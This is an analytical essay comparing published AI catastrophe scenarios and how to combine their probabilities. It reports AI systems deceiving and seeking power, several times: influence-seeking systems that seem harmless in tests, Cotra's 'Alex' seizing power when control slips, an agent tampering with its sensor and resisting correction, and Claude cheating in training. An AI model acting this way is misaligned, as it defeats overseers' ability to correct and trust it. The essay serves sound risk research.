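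The other story is about systems that seek influence. Training tries out a huge number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would score well too, because it would need a good score to be deployed. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before the system was sophisticated enough to fake it. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

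Tests may then make things worse by favouring systems that are good at seeming harmless. For a long time these systems are useful and cause little trouble. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack makes several of them fail at once, when people depend on them too heavily to recover. Influence-seeking systems now have more to gain by taking control than by cooperating, and people cannot get rid of them.

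The doubts about instrumental convergence affect these stories unequally. Christiano's argument about influence-seeking uses a version of the claim that many goals lead to similar behaviour, so Thorstad's and Gallow's objections apply to it. His story about measurement needs only optimisation, imperfect measures and competition, so it would hold up even if no AI system ever sought power. Christiano offered the details of both stories as illustrations of a more general problem, not as forecasts, and wrote that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely".

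In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside group the risks by cause: malicious use, which is intentional; an AI race, which comes from the competitive environment; organisational risks, which are accidental; and rogue AIs, where the cause is inside the system. They chose this approach because risk managers try to identify what could go wrong before it does.

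In their bioterrorism example, the AI doesn't have to seek power or disobey anyone. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the training and access to technology to create new pathogens, and they assume the chance of a devastating engineered pandemic is proportional to that number. An AI assistant that could guide an amateur through the work might make that group many times larger. They also describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers modified a drug-design AI to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, though these were only designs that somebody would still have to make and use.

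Hendrycks and colleagues say that some of the catastrophes they list are incompatible with others, so they could not all happen in the same future. This does not weaken a disjunctive argument, which requires only that at least one of them happen.

Lists like these can also list different kinds of thing. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, points out that people use the word "risk" for an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. Sotala lists events, while Hendrycks and colleagues list causes. One cause can lead to several events, and one event may need several causes. For instance, if a malicious person deliberately released an uncontrolled AI agent, Hendrycks and colleagues would count it as malicious use, although the result would be a rogue AI. Four entries on a list of causes are therefore not four separate routes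 to catastrophe.

### Harms that become catastrophic together

In a polycrisis, no single harm has to be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bales names his three claims HARMS, INTERACTION and CATASTROPHE, and defends them one at a time.

The harms that Bales counts under HARMS include surveillance, accidents, falling wages, unemployment, cyberattacks and disinformation. The claim can be true even if some of them never happen. He admits that the number of harms on the list is partly a matter of convenience, since anyone could split disinformation into what people spread on Monday and what they spread on Tuesday. The division only has to be natural and useful. A long list is therefore not evidence of a large risk, because anyone can lengthen it by dividing the same harms more finely.

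INTERACTION is the claim that the harms together would be much worse than the sum of the harm each would do alone. For example, suppose a city's hospitals can treat 100 emergency patients a day. They could treat everyone injured by a cyberattack that hurts 80 people a day, or everyone sent in by an outbreak that adds 80 patients a day. If both happen at once, 60 people a day go without treatment.

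Bales mentions some interactions between pairs of harms. Hackers might steal the knowledge needed for a weapon, for example, and people alienated by inequality might believe disinformation more easily. But he relies mainly on a general mechanism, much like the one in the hospitals, by which some harms reduce society's ability to deal with all the others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, as when Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks. Rich people can buy protection from many of the harms and so have less reason to do anything about them. Disinformation can stop people from agreeing on what the problem is.

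CATASTROPHE is the hardest claim to defend, and Bales calls his argument for it speculative. He describes three ways the damage could become existential. A few people, companies or states could gain so much power that nobody could ever take it back, or institutions could hand so many decisions to competing AI systems that no human was in charge of the result. The third is an AI takeover, which he had seemed to exclude by assuming there would be no insatiable agents. He explains that his assumptions describe only the starting point, and that a polycrisis could change the world enough to make them false.

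This use of takeover partly answers the objection that ordinary power-seeking is too weak to cause a catastrophe. In a stable society, an AI system would need extraordinary ability to seize control and an extraordinarily strong drive for power to take the risk. Much less of both might be enough in a society that had already handed most decisions to AI systems and could no longer organise a response. Bales says that he is strengthening existing arguments for takeover, not supplying a new one.

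Interactions can also reduce harm. A dramatic accident might lead governments to regulate AI carefully, which would make other accidents less likely. Bales mentions this possibility but sets it aside because he wants to understand how things could go as badly as possible. That is a reasonable way to find a scenario worth studying, but we can't use it to estimate how likely the scenario is.

Similarly, in Kasirzadeh's *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken the systems that society depends on, until an event that society could once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse. She contrasts this with the *decisive* hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe.

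Her example is set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals hack into people's homes through smart refrigerators and mirrors. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them unwilling to trust anyone who tries to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Society cannot recover from the collapse the cyberattack triggers because of the damage done in the years before it.

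Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilisation, citing Covid, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. Greater connection explains why a collapse might spread, but not why nobody would recover from it. Covid is an awkward example because the world did recover.

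Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many small effects. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic, and that it gives governments a reason to monitor many sectors for signs of an approaching critical threshold. She does not say where the thresholds are. Until somebody finds out, her hypothesis is compatible with almost any amount of social trouble, and with a long period in which trouble accumulates and society copes.

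Criticism affects arguments of this type differently than it affects lists of sufficient routes. Showing that AI will not cause mass unemployment would not weaken Hendrycks and colleagues' story about bioterrorism. It would weaken most of Kasirzadeh's story, in which unemployment feeds unrest, unrest weakens governments, and weak governments are worse at dealing with everything else.

### A case that needs no particular story

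Amodei begins *The Adolescence of Technology* by asking readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. He lists five things that a national security adviser would worry about. The country might have hostile intentions. Terrorists might use its people. A dictator or a company might control it and use it to seize power. It might disrupt the world economy just by taking part in it. The rapid changes it brought might also have destabilising effects that are hard to foresee.

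Amodei uses the term "autonomy risk" for the danger that AI systems will have hostile intentions. Companies have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat in tests, so he rejects the reassuring view that AI systems will do only what their developers train them to do. He also rejects the pessimistic view that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power.

He sets out the pessimistic argument in some detail. Developers train a system on many tasks, such as writing an app or designing a drug, and gaining power helps with most of them. The system therefore learns either to want power or to reason about each task in a way that leads to gaining power. It then treats the real world as one more task and takes power from people.

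Amodei thinks this argument mistakes a vague point about incentives for proof. He believes people who don't build AI systems every day badly misjudge "how easy it is for clean-sounding stories to end up being wrong". The argument depends on predicting what a system will learn from millions of training environments, which researchers have repeatedly failed to do.

He also objects to what he sees as a hidden assumption that an AI system pursues a single narrow goal and chooses whatever means would achieve it. Anthropic's researchers have found instead that a model picks up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or *personas*, in its initial training on human writing. Later training seems mostly to select among these personas rather than create a new goal. It can also teach the model how to carry out a task, so the model does not have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

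He then offers what he calls a more moderate and more robust version of the pessimistic view. AI models develop many strange and unwanted behaviours, for many different reasons. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, which matters more as models take on longer tasks. Some will also be destructive, at first on a small scale and later, with more capable models, perhaps on the scale of humanity. The argument doesn't require predicting which behaviour it will be, because an intelligent, autonomous system that acts coherently and is hard to control is dangerous whatever the details.

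Amodei gives examples, but his argument does not depend on them. A model trained on many stories about AI rebellions might come to expect that it would rebel too. It might conclude that humanity deserved extinction for its treatment of animals, or that it was playing a video game whose aim was to defeat everyone else. It might develop a personality that we would call paranoid or violent in a person. It might also have a power-hungry character, like someone who enjoys being an evil mastermind more than anything the scheming could achieve.

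One of Anthropic's experiments makes this less far-fetched. The company told Claude, its AI model, not to cheat, but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated and, on Amodei's account, concluded that it was a bad person and began to behave destructively in other ways. The company solved the problem by telling Claude that cheating was welcome because it would reveal flaws in the environments. Both the failure and the remedy would have been hard to predict from a general theory of which actions help an AI achieve its goals, which supports Amodei's view that such theories miss a lot.

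This argument still holds if any one example is refuted, but it provides very little basis for estimating how likely a catastrophe is. That likelihood depends on how many unwanted behaviours are coherent, how many of the coherent ones are destructive, and how many of the destructive ones developers would fail to catch. Amodei gives no number for any of these. He concludes only that misalignment is a real risk and is not trivial to address.

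### Critics who think power-seeking is not one story among many

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), finds this conclusion too modest to disagree with. He objects much more to Amodei's account of the pessimists, and calls the claim about a single goal a straw man. He quotes a reply from Yudkowsky, who says that he and others talked about an AI that wanted only paperclips because it made the reasoning easier to explain. Yudkowsky says an AI that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would act the same way.

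Mowshowitz adds that even an AI that tried to be virtuous or follow rules would see reasons to become more powerful. He accepts that current models are psychologically complicated, but he expects this to fade as they improve. He thinks the complications are ways of coping with limited ability, which people also lose when they become very good at something.

Yudkowsky's reply answers the objection to assuming a *single* goal, but it leaves open whether one of the AI's hundred goals could be for people to stay in charge. An AI that wanted paperclips, staples and mechanical clocks would have no reason to spare anyone, but it might have one if it also cared a great deal about human control. Amodei's findings about personas are relevant because a system that learns its motivations from human writing may well pick up some of those that restrain people.

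Other critics regard convergence as a fact about the world, not a story, and say it helps to explain markets, biology, computer security and much of human conflict. Yudkowsky made this argument before Amodei's essay appeared. If a plan really would produce more paperclips, he said, that is a truth about reality and not about the mind that finds the plan. The danger comes from any search good enough to find it. On this view, Amodei's paranoid or power-hungry personas are only different starting points, since any of them would find power useful once capable enough.

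These critics also argue that people can't avoid the problem by building a milder system. They say an AI that didn't tend to seek power in some form would be too weak to do what its makers wanted. And even if somebody built one that was both mild and strong, somebody else could build a stronger one without the mildness, with less effort.

Defenders of Amodei reply that an AI can understand a reason without acting on it. An AI that writes software might realise that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing a program. If training has shaped it to write code, it may understand this argument and still keep writing code. It would take over only if training had shaped it to do whatever made the finished program most likely. People act in both ways. Reaching the Moon required careful reasoning from ends to means, but experienced professionals mostly do what years of practice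 have made natural.

Both sides can accept that many effective plans involve gaining power. They disagree about which plans a trained system will choose, and Turner identified this gap between facts about plans and facts about minds. The claim that somebody will build a stronger, less restrained system helps close the gap, but only by adding a premise about competition between developers. The critics' argument then depends on an AI race as well as instrumental convergence, and Hendrycks and colleagues already list the race separately.

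### How risk analysts write a list

Engineers had to draw up lists of possible disasters long before anyone did it for AI. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick gave the standard definition in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They said that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They defined risk as the complete set of answers:

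R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, for i = 1, 2, …, N + 1

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ is the damage it would do. An analyst can rank the scenarios by damage and add up their probabilities from the worst down to find how likely the damage is to reach or exceed any given level.

Most lists of AI failure stories only partly address how likely the failures are. Hendrycks and colleagues say that some of their catastrophes are more likely than others, but they don't give probabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki explicitly decline to estimate the probability of extinction or to combine their pathways in one equation. This may be wiser than inventing numbers, but it means that such a list can identify sources of danger without indicating how great the danger is.

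The "+ 1" in the formula stands for a catch-all category. Critics of risk analysis had complained that the possible scenarios are endless, so every list is incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick replied that an analyst can complete the list by adding an entry for everything not on it. The argument is then about what probability to give that entry. The neighbour who listed four ways for water to get into the cellar left this entry out, so the 68% estimate is right only if there is no fifth way.

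Experience provides some evidence about the catch-all category. If many similar reactors have run for years without an unlisted kind of accident, such accidents are probably rare. Experience is much less informative about AI, because the systems that people worry about most are more capable than any that have been in use for long, and a good record with one generation of models is only weak evidence about the next.

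Lists of AI risks differ in how they handle risks they don't name. Hendrycks and colleagues have no catch-all among their four categories, though they warn that AI could help people create dangerous technologies that nobody can imagine today. Amodei's worry about indirect effects is closer to a catch-all, and his argument about misalignment is closer still, because it amounts to a catch-all entry with a few examples. He gives that entry most of the weight, whereas most lists give it very little.

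### How lists mislead

There is good evidence that people give the catch-all category too little weight. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram that divided the reasons a car might not start into seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". They asked people how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

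People who saw the whole tree put about 8% of the failures under "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the starting system, the ignition or vandalism. The first group had attributed 39% of failures to those branches, so "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%, but it rose to only 14%. The second group gave most of the missing failures to the branches they could still see, and the battery's share went from 26% to 43%. When the researchers removed the battery, the fuel system and the engine instead, "all other problems" should have reached 61% but reached only 23%. Professional mechanics did better, but still gave the category only about half of what they should have.

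Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. An author who splits misuse into biological, chemical and cyber attacks but leaves misalignment as a single entry may therefore make readers more worried about misuse without giving them new evidence.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler studied a related effect in *Support Theory* (1994). They asked Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. The average answer for "natural causes" was 58%, but the average answers for heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes", which cover the same deaths, added up to 73%. Dividing unnatural causes into accidents, homicide and the rest raised the total from 32% to 53%. They called this *unpacking* and argued that a specific description reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked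 and makes the ones they had thought of more vivid.

People might have taken each question as a hint that the cause was important. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked people to write down the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples had exactly that many children. The digit was plainly arbitrary, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

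A detailed list of AI disasters doesn't necessarily exaggerate the danger. When students considered natural causes of death in detail, their estimates moved closer to the actual share of about 92%, but when they considered unnatural causes in detail, their estimates moved further from the actual share of about 8%. The experiments show that the same person can give different answers to what is really the same question, but they don't show which answer is better.

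A reader can test how much an estimate depends on the presentation. One test is to write down a probability for AI catastrophe as a whole before reading any stories, then a probability for each story and for the catch-all category afterwards. Another is to hide a few entries and see whether the catch-all grows by the probability those entries had. If the numbers change a lot, they are not yet stable enough to support strong conclusions.

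Unpacking can also lower estimates. In later experiments, people who read a list of atypical examples sometimes gave a category a lower probability than people who read only its name, perhaps because the odd examples made the whole category seem odd. Amodei's example of a model that mistakes the world for a video game could likewise leave some readers less worried about misalignment than if he had given no examples.

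## Checking whether the stories are really separate

A list of failure stories is strong only if no single discovery would rule out most of them. Suppose the second neighbour's four sources of water could each flood the cellar only when a nearby river was high. A dry spring would then rule out all four, so the neighbour would really have only one argument.

Bales's warning that anyone can lengthen a list of harms by dividing them more finely applies to stories too. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* sorts several dozen possible catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and whose actions cause the disaster. In four of them, a misaligned AI kills people to gain world domination when it turns on its creators, causes a catastrophe to escape while it is still confined, uses the atoms in human bodies as material while it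 hides on the internet, and fills the world with paperclips once it rules the Earth. These are successive stages in the growth of the same AI, and developers who gave it the right goals would prevent all four.

Turchin and Denkenberger conclude from the length of their list that no single solution will be enough. They are probably right, because some entries, such as terrorists using simple AI in biotechnology, don't depend on a misaligned superintelligence. But a few entries with such different causes support the conclusion better than several dozen that overlap.

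### Ten threat models with two endings

In 2022, DeepMind's safety researchers looked for overlap of this kind in ten threat models. *Threat Model Literature Review* summarises each one and lists its strengths and weaknesses, mainly to help choose research projects. The team then sorted the models by the technical cause of the misalignment (reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation or both) and by the path from there to catastrophe. That path could be an AI that seeks power, or complicated interactions between many systems that people depend on and cannot easily stop.

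| Technical cause | Models that end in power-seeking | Models that end in interacting systems |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 5 | 0 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 2 | 0 |

Eight of the ten stories lead to catastrophe through power-seeking, although they can look very different. In a story by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, a company in a hurry uses human feedback to train a model called Alex on many kinds of task. Alex learns to appear well behaved while people are in control, and seizes power when their control slips. In a paper by Michael Cohen and colleagues, developers reward an agent for keeping a room at the right temperature. The agent works out that its reward depends on the sensor's reading rather than the actual temperature, so it tampers with the sensor and then has a reason to stop anyone from undoing the change. Showing that AI systems would not seek power on a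 dangerous scale would refute both stories.

The team concluded that alignment researchers agree more than their disputes suggest, because many of the threat models make similar arguments about the source of the risk. Researchers still disagree about how hard alignment is and what would count as a solution. The team's preferred model combines both technical causes with power-seeking.

The two technical causes matter less to these stories than power-seeking does. The team noted that the five models in the middle row would still work without one of the causes, so they could hold even if training feedback were perfect. The team also thought that Carlsmith's argument covered many of the others. A list that includes both his argument and Cotra's therefore counts much of the same danger twice.

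Eight threat models that share a premise do not provide eight independent reasons to believe it. The team also chose well-known writings in which the main source of risk is technical, and left out those in which people make bad decisions about how to use AI. The review is therefore good evidence that arguments about misalignment overlap, but not of how much they overlap with arguments about war or terrorism. One of the researchers later wrote that the sorting still seemed right, but was unsure how likely language models were to become deceptive in the way the team's threat model describes.

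### Whether "you get what you measure" needs power-seeking

One of the two models in the last column is the *Production Web*, a story by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In it, companies automate their management and then their engineering to avoid losing to competitors that do. Goods become very cheap, but even board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive. Competition pushes all of them in the same direction, regardless of which one automates first.

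The other is Christiano's story about measurable goals, often called "you get what you measure". The reviewers found his original post ambiguous about power-seeking, and his later comments suggested he had imagined it as part of the story. They analysed a version without it, partly because that made the story most different from the others. The story is therefore listed separately in the table partly because of the version they chose.

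Some critics think this version would not threaten humanity's existence. They argue that people could still improve AI even if they became unable to do without it. Banning social media would be very hard, for example, but YouTube has already changed its recommendation system, which once maximised clicks, to learn from human feedback. On this view, a bad measure becomes permanent only if the AI resists correction, so the story is a version of the power-seeking one.

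Others reply that training can produce deception without any such motive. Training on human ratings rewards whatever looks good to the raters. They may give a higher score to an answer with a hidden mistake than to one with an acknowledged mistake, so training can select for misleading answers even if the model has no plan to mislead. People often deceive each other in a similar way, by persuading themselves of a flattering story and then repeating it sincerely.

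One participant objected that deception alone would do limited damage, because a model that misled everyone it talked to would not be working towards any particular goal. The reply was that companies will let AI run most large systems because doing so is profitable, and that systems that happen to mislead people in ways that gain influence will tend to make more money, so competition will favour them whether or not they intend anything. The objector accepted that reward hacking could be the only technical cause of an existential catastrophe if social conditions were bad enough.

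This dispute is partly about what "power-seeking" means. The competition story includes power-seeking in the broad sense of any behaviour that gains and keeps control, but it does not require the narrower kind, which is pursuing power because power would help with a goal. The narrower meaning is more useful for checking whether the stories on a list are separate, because Thorstad and Gallow question that kind of power-seeking.

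The rest of the dispute is about whether people could lose the ability to correct AI systems that never resisted correction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument that they could. Economies and states now need people's work and consent, which gives people some power over them through strikes, votes and choices about what to buy. As AI replaces human work, these checks may weaken. People might then see what was wrong with a measure but be unable to make anyone change it.

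To help decide whether this story depends on power-seeking, researchers could study organisations that rely on AI systems built around poor measures, and check whether fixing the measures becomes harder as the organisations grow more dependent. They would need cases where the AI does nothing to resist. If correction remains easy, the story probably does need power-seeking. If it becomes much harder, the story should be listed separately, though somebody would still have to show that the damage could become permanent.

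A DeepMind researcher who took part in the discussion was much more worried about explicit deception, in which the system in some form works out that deceiving people is the better option. The researcher guessed that the odds were about 20 to 1 that an existential catastrophe caused by misalignment would involve explicit deception, and thought that preventing those catastrophes would leave little risk. The second judgement matters more for a list of threat stories, because a new story adds only the risk that the others don't cover.

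The researcher's opponent argued that a story with fewer assumptions deserves more probability. This is true when one story is the other with some details removed. But the researcher pointed out that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which gives no idea how to prevent it.

### Whether to separate misuse from misalignment

Most lists separate misuse from misalignment, but some plausible scenarios don't fit either category. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, describes AI that gives a group of people what they want at the expense of future or distant resources that they don't care about. Nobody in that scenario has to want a disaster. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* makes the related point that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but many people would accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

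In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI, Ngo proposes dropping the distinction between harm caused by a person and harm caused by an AI system. The distinction makes sense when AI systems are tools. When they are agents, a person can misuse one by telling it to pursue a harmful goal on its own, and what happens next may look the same as if the AI had chosen the goal.

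He argues that the technical work also overlaps. Monitoring what AI systems do takes much the same tools as monitoring what users do with them. Finding a model that will eventually turn on its developers resembles finding one with a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger planted to change its behaviour. Stopping AI systems from passing each other harmful hidden messages resembles stopping *jailbreaks*, inputs written to get around a model's safeguards.

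Ngo thinks the size of the group behind an attack matters more than whether a person or an AI leads it. Releasing powerful models for anyone to download looks reckless if terrorists are the main danger in biological warfare, but it might even help if governments are, because governments will have the models anyway and everyone else could use them for defence. Similarly, a misaligned AI on a lone server is a different problem from one that a major army uses everywhere. He suggests that researchers study *misaligned coalitions*, which are groups of people and AI systems that try to gain power illegitimately. Researchers would not always have to know who is in charge.

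Under this proposal, a list no longer counts the same attack twice, once with a human leader and once with an AI leader. It also separates dangers that would otherwise all be called "misuse", such as those from a terrorist cell and a military government. But Christiano's measurement story and the Production Web have no obvious place on the list, because neither requires anyone to seize power illegitimately.

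The merged list would also hide a conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that an AI takeover requires a misaligned system, whereas people who want to use AI to rule the world need a system aligned well enough to carry out their plans. Work that makes AI more obedient could therefore reduce one danger and increase the other. They give the example of *constitutional AI*, a method in which a language model supplies feedback for training. Its inventors acknowledged that it makes it easier to train models, including harmful ones, to behave as their creators intend.

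Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think the conflict is unavoidable. Alignment comes in degrees, and an AI aligned with everyone's interests would not help one group dominate the rest. But they think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse, because people can use them to align a system with almost any goal. This is compatible with much of what Ngo says. Better monitoring could help against both dangers even if greater obedience helps against only one, so it makes sense to group the dangers when planning monitoring but not when deciding whose instructions an AI should follow.

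### How researchers have divided the probability

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance which stories they found most likely, and 75 replied. The researchers had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among five scenarios and "other scenarios". *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) gives the results.

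| Scenario | Average probability |
|---|---|
| One hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 16% |
| Many AI systems seek influence and then fail catastrophically | 16% |
| AI systems pursue measurable goals until people permanently lose some influence over the future | 18% |
| War made worse by AI, or deliberate misuse | 26% |
| Other scenarios | 25% |

The researchers disagreed strongly despite the even spread. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one researcher, while 96% of the researchers gave at least one scenario 10% or less. They were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Most of the other scenarios they described had no public write-up, though at least a few were variations on those already listed.

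The survey separated the scenarios partly by definition. For example, an outcome counted under measurable goals only if neither of the first two scenarios also occurred. One of its authors later acknowledged that the scenarios did not fully exclude each other.

The first two scenarios depend on power-seeking and together have 32% of the probability. If Christiano's measurement story also depends on it, which is disputed, the share rises to 50%. An argument against power-seeking would then remove about half of what these researchers were worried about, instead of a third.

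More recent surveys have asked different questions, so they do not directly update these numbers. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks over the next five years. For 18 of the risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more if nobody took further precautions. But a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of an existential one.

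Several of the 24 risks overlap. The experts gave 21.5% to dangerous capabilities and 21.0% to weapons and cyberattacks, and Saeri and colleagues say an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs to both. Competition between developers has its own entry, at 16.6%, although the danger is that it leads them to release unsafe systems, which could then cause the disasters in other entries. The survey did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was.

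Priorities may have shifted since 2020. In a poll of 59 attendees at a meeting on existential risks in early 2026, 73% wanted more work on the danger that people will use AI to take over. Opinion leaned slightly against putting more resources into work on takeover by misaligned AI. Respondents may have favored work on the first danger because they thought it was neglected, not because they thought it was more likely.

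### Looking for shared premises

A reader can check a list by taking the stories two at a time and asking which premise, if false, would remove both. Consider four stories:

- **Takeover:** a misaligned AI seeks power and permanently disempowers humanity.
- **Measurement:** AI systems that pursue measurable goals run society until people can no longer correct them.
- **Dictatorship:** a small group uses obedient AI to seize power permanently.
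- **Pandemic:** an amateur follows an AI model's instructions and releases an engineered virus that humanity does not recover from.

All four assume that people will keep building more capable AI. Few people in these debates doubt that, so the table includes only premises that are more open to question.

| Pair | Premise that would remove both if it were false |
|---|---|
| Takeover and measurement | Developers cannot reliably get AI to pursue what people really want |
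| Takeover and dictatorship | Advanced AI could overpower the rest of humanity |
| Takeover and pandemic | None |
| Measurement and dictatorship | AI can replace most of the people whose cooperation governments now need |
| Measurement and pandemic | None |
| Dictatorship and pandemic | AI systems will help people to carry out very harmful plans |

No premise in the table supports all four stories, so an objection to any one premise would not refute the whole list. But the takeover and dictatorship stories rely on the same belief about what advanced AI could do, so someone who already believes the takeover story learns less from the dictatorship story than from the pandemic story. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, anyone who thinks a misaligned AI could disempower humanity should accept that people in control of an equally powerful AI could do it too.

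The answers depend on how someone tells the stories. If the measurement story needs power-seeking, the first pair shares a second premise, and the objections to instrumental convergence count against both stories. Every pair would share a premise as vague as "something goes wrong with AI", so it helps to look for premises that evidence could count against.

This test can miss conditions that make a story more likely without being necessary for it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that competitive pressure may weaken safeguards. A company in a race might skip both the tests that would have revealed a power-seeking model and those that would have shown that its model could help someone make a virus. Either disaster could happen without a race, so competition does not appear in the table, but a race would make both more likely.

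## Combining the probabilities

The importance of a shared cause, such as a race between developers, depends on how the probabilities combine. If each of five failure stories has a 4% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens could be anywhere from 4% to 20%.

| How the five stories are related | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| They always happen together | 4% |
| They all depend on one shared condition | 9.2% |
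| They are independent | 18.5% |
| No two can happen in the same future | 20% |

If the five stories are independent and each has a 4% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18.5%. If no two can happen in the same future, their chances add up to 20%.

The 9.2% comes from assuming a shared condition that has a 10% chance of holding. Each story has a 40% chance if the condition holds and can't happen otherwise, so its overall chance is still 4%. But the stories now tend to happen in the same futures. At least one happens in 92% of the futures where the condition holds, so the overall chance of at least one is 92% of 10%, or 9.2%.

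Evidence also affects the totals differently. Refuting one of five independent stories lowers the total from 18.5% to about 15%. Showing that the shared condition won't hold lowers the total from 9.2% to zero, and showing that it will hold raises the total to 92%.

All this assumes the 4% figure. A failure story usually has several steps, so someone has to estimate the probability of each step before combining the stories.

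### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and then multiplied the probabilities.

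| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
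| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Two of the 40% estimates substantially lower the result. On alignment, Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need one that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it actually encounters, and he expected ordinary testing to reveal many of the problems. On disempowerment, he noted that $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of humans losing control. Still, he thought a world that had allowed that much damage would be in serious trouble.

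Carlsmith treated 5% as a rough estimate. Low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his best estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Reviewers disagreed far more. In the 12 reviews that Carlsmith began publishing in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), estimates range from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). Half of the reviewers gave 2% or less.

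Similar totals can also come from opposite opinions. The philosopher David Wallace gave only a 10% chance that people could build such systems by 2070, but a 95% chance of trillion-dollar damage if the earlier premises held. An anonymous software engineer gave 90% and 10%, respectively, and both totals came to 2%. AI has advanced very quickly since then, which makes the first premise more probable. If it were certain and nothing else changed, Wallace's total would rise to about 17% and the engineer's only to about 2.5%.

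### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think the method itself produces numbers that are too low. Yudkowsky named the problem the *multiple-stage fallacy* in 2016, using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as his example. In August 2015 Silver had listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and given each a 50% chance, which made Trump's overall chance about 2% (0.5⁶). By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's method then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave 74%.

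Yudkowsky thinks people who make this mistake usually go wrong in three ways. Most importantly, they don't assume that the earlier stages really happened when they estimate the later ones. A candidate who has won four stages is stronger than the forecaster believed, so the later stages deserve much higher probabilities. Even people who know this find it hard to adjust far enough when they are only imagining the earlier wins. They may also overlook other routes to the same outcome. Finally, people tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the range, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by adding stages. For example, if someone gives a step a 64% chance and then splits it into two equally likely halves, they should give each half 80%. If they give each half 70% instead, the step's probability falls to 49% without any new evidence.

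But the multiplication itself is correct. For any three events:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The mistakes are in the numbers that people put into the formula. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work. Kaufman replied that he had estimated each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. He had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was much more likely than the others. He also wanted to see how well the method had worked for other people before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter in that discussion recalled that the top forecasters in a large prediction tournament had used the method all the time.

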